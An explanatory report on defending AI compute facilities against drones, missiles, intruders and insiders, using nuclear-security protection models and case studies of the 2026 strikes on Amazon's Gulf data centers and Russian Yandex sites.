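# Protecting AI Data Centers Against Physical Attack and Sabotage at Short Notice

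## What has to be protected, and how warning time is counted

An artificial intelligence (AI) compute facility is a data center used mainly to train or run AI models on thousands of specialized chips. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the biggest sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build. Their owners cannot move them or hide them from satellites. In 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones hit data centers in Russia.

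The discipline of physical protection predates AI data centers, and much of it comes from nuclear security. Two of its main sources are Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of Sandia training slides, lists the three questions a designer begins with: what are the assets, what threat must the system withstand, and how much protection is enough?

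### The parts of a facility

An AI compute facility looks from the outside like a group of very large warehouses. Inside, long halls hold racks (metal cabinets full of servers), and the servers hold the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom chips that do similar work. One AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary processors draws 5 to 15, according to a 2026 article on data centers as military targets that Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Nearly everything else on the site powers, cools or connects the racks.

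*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how data centers are powered. Electricity usually arrives from the grid at high voltage. A substation lowers the voltage, and a central distributor sends the current to the racks and the cooling plant. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes, and diesel generators start if the outage lasts longer. The computing hardware uses about 70 to 90 percent of the electricity and the cooling system about 10 to 30 percent.

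Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat. Air or water carries the heat out of the halls to chillers, which pass it to the outside air, or to cooling towers, which evaporate water and need a constant supply of it. Some of the larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons (about 19 million liters) of water a day, according to Vogt and Kollars. Fiber-optic cables connect the site to the internet, and a much denser network inside the halls connects the chips to one another. The staff consists of technicians who replace failed parts, operators in a control room, guards, and often a changing group of contractors, since owners tend to switch on the first halls while builders are still working on the next.

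An attacker can therefore stop the chips without touching them. Vogt and Kollars point out that an enemy can strike the local power, water and data lines as well as the building. Some of these lines are outside the fence and belong to somebody else, and the facility's owner may have no right to guard them.

In November 2026, a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. When Pilz and Heim wrote in 2023, a typical new data center had a capacity of about 20 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centers, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

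These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The trend is clearer than any single figure. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 760,000 in May 2026, so more and more of what has to be protected is in one place.

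"One place" can mean several buildings, because Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator and stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). A single drone that hits one hall on such a campus may leave the others intact, but a fault in a substation that serves all the halls would affect every one of them.

### Why one failure stops a training job, and what failover can do

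Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, in a long series of small steps. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and one chip would take too long to train them, so engineers split the model and its training data across many thousands of chips. In each step, every chip computes its share of the work. The chips then exchange results, and the next step starts from the combined outcome. If one chip, cable or switch fails, a share is missing and the next step cannot start. Usually the whole job stops until engineers or their software remove the faulty part and restart the run from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. Spare machines and training methods that better tolerate failures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

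Chip failures routinely interrupt large computing jobs. For example, if each chip failed on average once in ten years, a job on 100,000 chips would have 10,000 failures a year, or one about every 53 minutes. Engineers have to plan for these interruptions, but they can restart the job only if most of the cluster is intact. An attack that destroys a hall or cuts its power for weeks would leave them without a cluster to restart on.

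Running a finished model for users is less easily disrupted than training one. The operator runs many copies of the model, each on a small group of chips, and when one copy fails, the others can take its requests. Many facilities do both training and serving. Epoch AI cautions that a whole data center need not be used for one training run, so a defender cannot infer from a site's megawatts how much a single hit would interrupt.

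Cloud companies deal with the loss of a building through availability zones and failover. An availability zone is one or more data centers built to fail independently of the provider's other zones in the same region. Failover means moving a service to another site when the first one fails. *Availability Zones*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes zones that have separate power and cooling and lie up to about 100 km apart, close enough for a customer to keep live copies of data in more than one. These protections are not automatic for every service. AWS explains that customers have to design their applications to run in several zones, and that it does not copy their resources from one region to another unless they arrange it.

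AWS lists power and water failures, cut fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods as the shared dangers for this design. It does not list deliberate attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two zones has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the causes are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. That estimate does not apply to an enemy with several drones, who can choose to strike both zones on the same night.

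Failover for a large training run also requires another cluster of similar size, and companies that are short of chips do not leave one idle.

### Threats, from the longest warning to the shortest

Warning time is the time between the first detection of a threat and its arrival at the asset. It depends at least as much on where the defender first detects the threat as on how fast the attacker moves. The flight times below are round, illustrative figures.

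A long-range drone can give the most warning. At 50 meters per second, roughly the speed of a light propeller aircraft, it takes about five and a half hours to fly 1,000 km, so a country with sensors along the route can have hours of warning. A site that relies on its own radar has only minutes, because these drones can fly low enough for terrain and the curve of the earth to hide them from ground radar.

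A ballistic missile can be detected early, because satellites can register the heat of its launch, but its flight is short. A missile that averages 1.5 km per second covers 600 km in 400 seconds. These satellites, and the interceptors that can destroy such a missile, belong to states. (An interceptor is a missile, gun round or drone that destroys an incoming weapon.) A data center's operator has only the part of the 400 seconds that remains after the armed forces pass on the alarm, which may be enough to send people to shelter.

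Warning of an intruder on the ground begins when a sensor or guard detects him. The time left to respond, usually minutes, depends on how long the remaining fences, doors and walls delay him. A small drone launched from a nearby road or field may leave less than two minutes because, although it flies slowly, it starts close and passes over every fence.

The insider comes last because he starts out already past most of the sensors and barriers. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021) lists three advantages he has over an outsider, which are authorized access, authority over other people, and knowledge of the site and its defenses. In the handbook's example of authority, a guard supervisor can order a guard to skip the search of a vehicle. Insiders may act alone, help outsiders, or only pass on information, in which case a ground intruder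 arrives already knowing the route. A rule that nobody enters a sensitive room alone helps because the second person can detect an unauthorized act.

### Detection, delay and response

In nuclear security, stopping an attacker consists of three functions. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) contains their newest definitions.

Detection begins when a sensor or a person registers a possibly hostile act, and it ends only when someone has assessed the cause of the alarm. The probability of detection is therefore the chance that the sensor responds multiplied by the chance that the operator judges the alarm correctly. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the probability of detection is 0.72. If staff have learned to ignore a sensor's alarms, a better sensor raises this probability very little.

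Delay slows the attacker down, but according to the IAEA handbook, it helps the responders only if it comes after the first detection. A strong fence with no sensor on it slows an intruder but gives the guards no extra time to respond, because they have not yet been alerted. Response covers everything the guards do to reach the attacker (interruption) and then to defeat him or make him give up (neutralization).

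The IAEA treats deterrence separately and warns that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that its defenses deterred anyone.

This model compares the time the attacker needs to complete his remaining tasks, such as climbing a fence, crossing a yard, forcing a door and doing the damage, with the time the defenders need after the first alarm to assess it, communicate and travel. The responders interrupt the attack only if they arrive before he finishes. Aragon calls this the principle of timely detection. It implies a critical detection point, which is the last point on the attacker's path at which detection still leaves the responders enough time.

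An analyst finds that point by working backwards. In a training example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the response time is 100 seconds and the analyst starts from the moment a thief leaves the site. Climbing out over the fence takes the thief 10 seconds and crossing the open area to reach it takes 30, for a total of 40. The analyst keeps adding earlier tasks until the total exceeds 100 seconds. A sensor must be at or before that point on the path to be useful.

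Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from an international training course, models theft as a two-way path and sabotage as a one-way path, since a saboteur, unlike a thief, does not have to get out again. The critical detection point therefore lies farther out when the attacker only wants to destroy the machines, and guards who could reach a thief in time may arrive too late to stop a saboteur.

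The formula for the effectiveness of the whole system is short:

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

P(interruption) is the probability that enough responders arrive in time. P(neutralization) is the probability that they prevail once they have arrived. The first of these comes from the sensors. If an attacker passes K sensors at or before the critical detection point, with detection probabilities P1 to PK, then

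P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P1) × (1 − P2) × … × (1 − PK)

P(interruption) is one minus the chance that every timely sensor misses the attacker. Suppose two timely sensors have detection probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 (again illustrative). The chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so P(interruption) is 0.88. If the guards win eight encounters out of ten, effectiveness is 0.88 × 0.8, or about 0.70. A third sensor at the door of the chip hall, past the critical detection point, adds nothing to this figure even if it never fails. Multiplying the chances of a miss assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is wrong if one power cut can disable them all.

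An attacker can choose any path, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each one. The IAEA handbook gives a small example with a fence and a gate on the perimeter and two doors and two walls around the inner building, which makes eight paths. Sandia National Laboratories takes the lowest result as the score of the whole system. If seven paths score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.40, the system scores 0.40, and money spent on the other seven does not raise that score until the eighth is improved.

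Tests can measure how often a sensor responds or how long a door holds, but Aragon calls P(neutralization) very difficult to measure, and the IAEA acknowledges that no method captures every factor in a fight. The Sandia course teaches a quick way to get a path's effectiveness from a computer model but labels it "now-discredited", because proper practice is to write out a full attack plan and simulate it or play it through. The formula seems most useful for comparing two designs or finding the step that fails, and it deserves little confidence as a forecast of how a real attack would end.

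### An intruder and the guards

Suppose, for illustration, that barriers delay an intruder for 4 minutes after the first alarm, and that the guards need 5 minutes from the alarm to reach him. The guards arrive one minute too late. The sensor that raised the alarm is past the critical detection point, so it adds nothing to P(interruption), however reliable it is.

Aragon separates three causes of such a failure, each with its own remedy. If detection is late, the owner can move the sensors outward. An intruder who passes a sensor 90 seconds earlier still has 5 minutes 30 seconds to go, and the guards arrive with 30 seconds to spare. If the delay is too short, another locked door that takes 90 seconds to get through has the same effect, but it has to stand between the sensor and the target, because delay before the alarm doesn't help the guards. If the response is slow, the owner can station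 guards closer or shorten the assessment of alarms. If assessment in the control room takes 1 of the 5 minutes and travel takes the other 4, better cameras might cut the assessment to 20 seconds. The guards would still be 20 seconds late, so the travel time has to shrink too.

A 30-second margin is also less safe than it sounds, because real times vary from one attempt to the next. EASI, a program that the Sandia course describes, allows for this by treating delay and response times as bell curves instead of fixed values. If the repaired system has an average delay of 5 minutes 30 seconds and an average response time of 5 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the average margin is 30 seconds with a standard deviation of about 42 seconds. The guards would then arrive in time in only about 76 percent of cases, so roughly one attack in four would still succeed.

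### Two drones

The IAEA's 2025 guidance does not explicitly cover attacks by aircraft or from a distance, although the agency holds that its general methods can serve there too. Carrying the model over to drones takes one change. No fence or door delays a drone, so the distance it still has to fly takes the place of the barriers:

warning time = distance at first detection ÷ speed

The defender has to subtract from this the time it takes to identify the object, decide what to do and launch something against it. The figures that follow, including the 120 seconds allowed for those three steps, are illustrative.

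| | Long-range drone | Small drone launched nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at first detection | 30 km | 2 km |
| Speed | 50 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Warning time | 600 s | 100 s |
| Identification, decision and launch | 120 s | 120 s |
| Time left | 480 s | −20 s |

The slower drone gets through because it arrives 20 seconds before the defender is ready to launch. A drone's critical detection point is the distance it covers in the 120 seconds, which is 6 km for the fast drone and 2.4 km for the slow one. In practice the point is farther out, because an interceptor needs time to reach its target.

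The owner can gain time against the nearby drone by detecting it earlier or by shortening the 120-second preparation time. Doubling the detection distance to 4 km gives 200 seconds of warning, which leaves 80 seconds to act after preparation. Halving the preparation time to 60 seconds, with detection still at 2 km, leaves 40 seconds, and by then the drone is 800 meters away. Much of the preparation time may be spent getting permission, which better radar would not shorten. If preparation still takes longer than the warning time, active defense (guards, jamming, interceptors) cannot be used against that drone. The owner can then rely only on hardening (nets, concrete, separation and burial), which reduces the damage and needs no warning.

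When time remains, it improves the second factor of the formula as well as the first. If one interception attempt takes 120 seconds and succeeds seven times in ten, 480 seconds allow four successive attempts against a single drone. If failures are independent, the chance that all four attempts fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. If ten drones arrive together and the site can still make only four attempts, each against one drone, at least six become leakers, meaning weapons that get past the active defense.

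## The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers, March 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. Within three days, Iranian drones had hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a near miss had damaged another in Bahrain. According to analysts cited by DefenseScoop, this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a US company's hyperscale data center, the very large kind that cloud companies run.

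The strikes hit general cloud data centers. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the disrupted services. Nothing in Amazon's notices indicates that any of the sites housed a large AI training cluster. But AI data centers also depend on power, cooling and firefighting, so much of what went wrong at these sites could happen at an AI facility.

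### The damage

Amazon announced the damage on its status page. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces the notices for the UAE, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces those for Bahrain. All times below are in UAE time.

At about 4:30 p.m. on March 1, objects struck a data center in one of the UAE region's three availability zones, causing sparks and a fire. In its first notice, at 4:51 p.m., Amazon wrote only that it was investigating, and for several hours it described a "localized power issue." At 9:41 p.m. Amazon explained that the fire department had shut off the power, including the generators, while fighting the fire. Backup generators protect a site against a grid failure, but they could not keep this one running because firefighters needed the power off. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn it back on.

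Amazon issued its first notice about Bahrain at 9:56 a.m. on March 2. Three minutes later, it reported trouble in a second UAE zone, about 17 hours after it first reported a disruption. At 4:19 a.m. on March 3, it confirmed that drones were the cause. The Stack pointed out that this was nearly 36 hours after the first report. Drones hit two UAE buildings directly, and another came down close to a building in Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and interrupted the power supply, and in some cases water from firefighting did further damage.

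Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarizes a more detailed internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. A direct hit on one Dubai building caused significant structural damage, put 14 server racks out of service, and affected five others. Water entered the rooms, and the cooling failed. A second building had an indirect hit and a smaller fire, which does not quite match Amazon's public account of two direct strikes. Large cloud data centers usually hold hundreds of racks or more, so if the rack count is right, most of the outage probably came from the fire, the water, and the loss of power and cooling.

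On March 2, Amazon expected recovery to take at least a day. On April 30 it changed the estimate to several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 UAE services that Amazon still listed as disrupted. The war had interrupted the repairs. Centrum.cz reports new drone activity affecting the Bahrain region on March 24, and in April the disruption of a second zone there took the whole region offline. On July 21, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the claim.

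Amazon published its conclusions on September 15 in two notices, which Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes. Amazon could not restore any data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone that failed first. Work continued on the other two UAE zones, including the one Amazon had described in March as operating normally. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE were still down, that insurance costs had risen sharply, and that the UAE was considering a more spread-out plan for its largest AI campus.

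### Why the other zones could not take over

On the first evening, the zones worked as Amazon had intended. Its main storage service, S3, kept running because it can survive the total loss of one zone. Most other services moved their traffic to the two remaining zones, and Amazon reported no impact on customers whose applications ran redundantly across zones. At 6:01 a.m. on March 2, Amazon still included other zones in the same region among the places it recommended customers move to. Its notice about the second zone came four hours later, and S3 began to fail.

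A storage scheme simpler than S3's shows why the second loss was so much worse than the first. The scheme splits a file into two halves, computes a third piece from both, and stores each piece in a different zone. Rebuilding the file takes any two of the three pieces, so the file survives the loss of one zone but not two.

Databases have a similar limit. A database with a copy in each of three zones commonly requires two copies to agree before it accepts a change, so that copies that lose contact can't accept contradictory changes. If two zones fail, the third copy may be unable to accept changes even if it is undamaged. The database company MongoDB, which runs customers' databases on Amazon's machines, advised those customers to restore a majority by adding voting copies in another region.

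Spare capacity ran short as well. If three equal zones each run at 60 percent of capacity and one fails, the remaining two can carry the whole load at 90 percent each. If two fail, the last zone would have to run at 180 percent. Mike Chapple, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, described this danger in the Associated Press article *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In the UAE, machines already running in the third zone continued to work, but for a time customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The second failure also disrupted the web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems, just when many of them needed to move their systems elsewhere.

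*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure to simultaneous damage at several sites. Amazon's notices suggest that the damage did not have to be simultaneous. The notices for the two UAE zones were about 17 hours apart, and the two failures in Bahrain were several weeks apart. After the first hit, a region has no reserve until repairs are complete, and any further hit before then can bring it down.

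The length of the repair therefore matters as much as the number of zones. Suppose attacks disable a zone on average once every 60 days, at random times. The chance of another such attack before engineers finish repairing a zone is about 2 percent if the repair takes one day and about 95 percent if it takes 180 days. Designers of availability zones usually plan for faults that engineers can fix in hours or days, but in the Gulf the repairs took months while the attacks continued.

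### Customers with copies in other regions

Keeping copies in several regions protected customers better than keeping more copies in one region. On March 2, MongoDB told customers with copies in several regions to expect little or no impact, and those whose databases ran mainly in the damaged zones to expect reduced service or none (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). By April 1, the databases in Bahrain were not working at all. Their owners could not move them to another region or restore them from backups, and MongoDB had no way to recover data that existed only there.

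Preparation also saved time. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes data for other businesses, posted a notice 76 minutes after Amazon's first one, advising customers who kept continuously updated copies elsewhere to switch to those copies, according to Snowflake's *AWS* (2026). Careem, a Gulf ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and reported full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz.

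Customers without copies of their data elsewhere had to make them during the emergency. Moving one petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 22 hours over a dedicated connection of 100 gigabits per second, longer than the 17 hours between the two UAE notices. Customers in Bahrain had more time. Amazon began to recommend migration after the first zone failed in March, and most customers had left before the region went down in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

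Cost is one reason some customers keep every copy of their data in one region. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Semafor that this is often cheaper because the data transfer costs less, but he recommends paying for a distant copy (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Some customers must also follow data-residency rules, which restrict where they may keep certain data. Amazon told customers to consider these rules when choosing a new region.

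Most of the evidence on how customers fared comes from Amazon and other companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Amazon has not published how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

### How a layered air defense works

Defending Amazon's sites against missiles was the job of the armed forces. The sites' fences, cameras and guards could keep out intruders but, as AP observed, offered no protection from missiles.

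A national air defense has several layers so that if one fails to stop a weapon, another layer can engage it, provided time remains. Radars and satellites detect the incoming weapon, and a command center combines their reports into a track, estimates where the weapon is going, and assigns a defender to it. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of the weapons that reach them, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent, of incoming weapons get past all three.

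The UAE's highest layer of air defense is the American THAAD system (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense). It destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them at altitudes of roughly 40 to 150 km, as they descend toward their targets. The American Patriot system works at lower altitudes and can also hit aircraft and cruise missiles, which fly under power like small jets. The UAE had also bought South Korea's medium-range Cheongung II and Russia's Pantsir-S1, a truck with guns and short-range missiles. Fighter jets can also shoot down drones, and British aircraft flew defensive missions in the UAE in the weeks after the strikes.

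A drone does not face all these layers. THAAD cannot engage a target flying a few hundred meters above the ground. Patriot can, but its missiles cost millions of dollars each, and using them on drones leaves fewer for ballistic missiles. This is one reason for the interest in low-cost interceptors. In the 80 percent example, a drone that faces only the last layer has a 20 percent chance of getting through, 25 times that of a missile that must pass all three.

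Low flight also shortens the warning. Because of the earth's curvature, a radar on a 10-meter mast can detect a drone at an altitude of 50 meters from no more than about 42 km away. At 50 meters per second, the drone covers that distance in 14 minutes. A radar aircraft at 9,000 meters has a line of sight of about 420 km to the same drone, a distance the drone would take more than two hours to fly. Australia announced in March that it would send one of these aircraft to the region.

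Even a country with dense air defenses has to choose which sites to protect, because short-range systems cover only the area around them. Jones quotes the analyst Jesse Marks, who asks whether governments are bringing data centers into the defenses that already cover refineries and desalination plants, or treating them as commercial real estate. The UAE has not said publicly how it treated Amazon's buildings in March.

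### The official counts, and what they mean for one building

The UAE Ministry of Defence published running totals during the war. By March 29, it had "dealt with" 1,914 drones since the attacks began, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Armed Forces honoured* (2026) gives the total that the government released on November 9 but not the dates it covers.

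| Date of count | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | 174 tracked, 161 intercepted | 8 | 689 detected, 645 intercepted | Detections and interceptions given separately |
| March 29 | 414 | 15 | 1,914 | "Dealt with" |
| November 9 | 705 | 37 | 2,875 | "Intercepted" |

Of the three counts, only the March 2 count gives both detections and interceptions, which are needed to calculate a success rate. The defenders intercepted 645 of the 689 drones they detected, or 93.6 percent, and did not intercept the other 44. The 13 ballistic missiles that they did not intercept fell into the sea. The November total is much larger, but nobody can calculate how many drones got through without knowing how many arrived.

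These are a government's own wartime figures, and they may be wrong in either direction. They leave out drones that nobody detected, which makes the defense look more effective than it was. Defenders may also deliberately let a drone go if it is heading for empty desert, and it then counts as a miss although it did no harm. Interceptions can also cause damage. Falling debris killed and injured people in the UAE and started fires.

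A national average is a poor guide to the risk at a single building. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of the 689 drones flew toward well-defended places, where the armed forces stopped 97 percent of them, and the other 89 toward poorly defended places, where they stopped 70 percent. That would be 582 plus about 62 interceptions, or 644 in total, almost exactly the official number. A drone aimed at a poorly defended place would have had a 30 percent chance of getting through, even though the national interception rate was close to 94 percent.

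### The leaker arithmetic

Even a very good defense will let something through if enough drones come. Suppose N drones fly toward one site, and the defense stops each of them with probability p, independently of the others. Then

expected number of leakers = N × (1 − p)

P(at least one leaker) = 1 − p^N

If the defense stops each drone with probability p = 0.95, an average of 1 drone in an attack of 20 gets through. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent. The table also shows results for a better defense, a nearly perfect one, and a total of 100 drones, which could be five attacks of 20.

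| Chance of stopping each drone | At least one leaker from 20 drones | At least one leaker from 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 64% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 18% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 2% | 10% |

If the UAE's 93.6 percent interception rate applied to every drone in a group of 20, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 73 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the defense would need about a 99.7 percent chance of stopping each drone.

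The column for 100 drones matters most to an owner who expects a long war. A defense that stops 99 percent of drones may protect a site for one night, but over five such attacks the site is more likely than not to be hit. The threat in the Gulf has not ended. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

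The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each interception is independent of the others. All the defenders may rely on the same radar, command center or stock of ammunition, and a failure there affects every interception that night. Suppose the defense stops each drone with probability 0.99 on nine nights out of ten, but the radar fails on the tenth and the probability drops to 0.59. The average is still 0.95, and the expected number of leakers from 20 drones is still one. The chance of at least one leaker falls from 64 to about 26 percent because the defense performs better on most nights, but about eight drones get through on the night the radar fails.

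Eight drones getting through on the same night can be worse for a cloud region than eight spread over many nights, because engineers can route around one damaged building, but a group of drones may hit several zones at once. An owner who looks only at the average number that get through would see no difference between the two defenses.

Limited ammunition creates a different kind of dependence, because the defenders may run out before the last drones arrive. If they can engage only 15 of the 20 drones and stop each of those with probability 0.95, the expected number that get through rises from 1 to 5.75. Dependence can also help the defenders, for example when the first drone alerts crews, who then react faster to the rest.

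A drone that gets through air defenses can miss its target and still disable a data center. In Bahrain, one that came down near the building did enough damage to disable a zone.

### What is still unknown about the warning

Nobody has said publicly whether the people in Amazon's buildings were warned before the drones struck. Amazon's notices do not mention a warning, and the company declined to answer The Stack's questions. It is also unknown how early the armed forces detected these drones and whether they fired at them.

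The UAE has a public alert system, which on August 18 sent phone alerts telling residents to take shelter in the nearest secure building (Khaleej Times, *UAE ministry releases footage showing air defence systems in action*, 2026). Officials send these alerts as a precaution even when an impact is unlikely, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE confirms missiles detected outside borders, situation stable after alert* (2026), and a technical fault triggered a false one on June 26. The alerts are useful for getting staff to shelter, but they are a poor reason to shut down a data center, because most such shutdowns would cause an outage at a building that no drone was going to hit.

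A few minutes' warning that a confirmed drone was heading for the site would be more valuable. Operators could start moving traffic to other zones before the power failed, rather than afterwards as they did on March 1. They could not move the stored data in that time, so customers whose only copy was in the building would still have lost it.

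## The Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers, October 2026

Seven months after the strikes in the Gulf, Ukrainian drones attacked six data centers in Russia in just over two weeks. Three of them belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, taxi and delivery services and a cloud business, and develops the YandexGPT language models. Two of the Yandex sites housed supercomputers for training AI models, so this campaign came closer to an attack on AI compute facilities than the one in the Gulf did.

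### From October 8 to October 23

*Цели обработки данных* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, contains the fullest record of the first five attacks. The capacities and most of the effects in the table come from it. The last row is based on The Insider's *Беспилотники атаковали дата-центр ФНС в Нижегородской области*.

| Date (overnight or morning) | Site | Capacity | What the owner or officials confirmed |
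|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | about 12 MW | Site stopped completely |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | 63 MW | Several modules disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | about 40 MW | Site stopped completely |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) | 82 MW planned | Attack confirmed, damage undisclosed |
| October 18 | VK, Leningrad region | undisclosed | Damage to transformers and a warehouse |
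| October 23 | Federal Tax Service, Gorodets | undisclosed | Attack on the town, damage to an unnamed "infrastructure" site |

Yandex Cloud's first public notice resembled Amazon's. The company had power problems in one availability zone from about 1:31 a.m. on October 8, and its updates did not mention drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defense industry, and it was unclear at first whether the plant or the data center was the target. A data center this close to a defense supplier is at risk even when it is not the target.

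The third strike disrupted more than 80 services. The governor said it also damaged substations in Vladimir and cut power to parts of the city (Free Press Journal, *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*).

Much less is certain about the other three sites. Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, said all its services were running normally, but users reported trouble with several, including its AI assistant GigaChat. The Balakovo building is not due for completion until 2027, so a hit there would not by itself explain the trouble. VK, which owns the social network VKontakte, also said its services were available. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, claimed serious damage, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured VK's network connectivity at 56 percent of normal, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s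 Leningrad region* (2026). The tax service had no outage.

The sources agree on the dates of the Yandex strikes, except for Cybernews' *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers*, which puts the start of the campaign in mid-October. They differ more on counts. Yandex had five data centers according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) and six according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), so the drones hit either three-fifths or half of them. Mediasat calls VK the fifth data center operator attacked, but VK was the third operator, and its data center was the fifth attacked. The tax service has two data centers according to The Insider, while UNIAN's *В России атакован ключевой дата-центр Федеральной налоговой службы* cites a 2015 announcement of three, each able to take over from the others.

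Ukraine presented the strikes as retaliation. Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers and telecom sites for a month, including some in central Kyiv. Some of the data centers suspended operations, and one attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households. Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that on the day of the Sasovo strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion", without explicitly claiming the attack. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Ukraine had limited its losses by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries, while Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia.

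### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is knowing that an enemy will probably attack a certain kind of site in the coming weeks or months. Tactical warning is detecting a particular attack already on its way, and warning time measures only tactical warning.

Russian data center owners had ample strategic warning. People in the industry had called attacks inevitable since late summer, and customers were already buying mobile data centers, according to a BBC investigation summarized in UA.News' *The son of an FSB general makes a living protecting Russian data* (2026). In August, President Vladimir Putin authorized the state to take control of critical infrastructure it judged poorly protected against drones. On October 6, two days before the first strike, Deputy Digital Minister Yevgeny Filatov called for moving computing power beyond the Urals, to regions he said drones had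 not yet targeted.

In the first half of 2026, insurance against terrorism and sabotage cost a data center 0.03 to 0.06 percent of the insured sum. From October 1, a week before the Sasovo strike, it cost 1 to 5 percent, according to Kommersant's *ЦОД под щитом* (2026).

If "late summer" means the end of August, the owners had about six weeks' warning. Building a new data center takes about a year and a half, so Filatov's advice could not have saved any of the Yandex sites, even if it had come in the spring. Six weeks is enough to copy data to a second region, rehearse a move, buy spare parts and perhaps protect some outdoor equipment.

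Before the strikes, Yandex regularly practiced shutting down sites and rerouting traffic, and it later said that it had also invested in reserve capacity. But it drilled for an accident that disabled one data center, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and the drones hit three data centers in four days.

Preparing to lose three sites requires far more spare capacity than preparing to lose one. A company with six equal sites needs 1.2 times the machines its full load requires to keep carrying that load after losing one site, and 2 times to keep carrying it after losing three. Yandex, whose sites are not equal, had far less spare capacity than that. It moved its load to other zones but had to limit the creation of new cloud resources because the remaining data centers did not have enough free capacity, according to MK's *«Железное сердце» под ударом* (2026).

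Companies can prepare more cheaply by deciding beforehand what to switch off. Yandex sharply reduced the features of its services to keep the main functions running. A company that has rehearsed this can survive the loss of several sites with less spare capacity, as long as its users can put up with a poorer service for some weeks.

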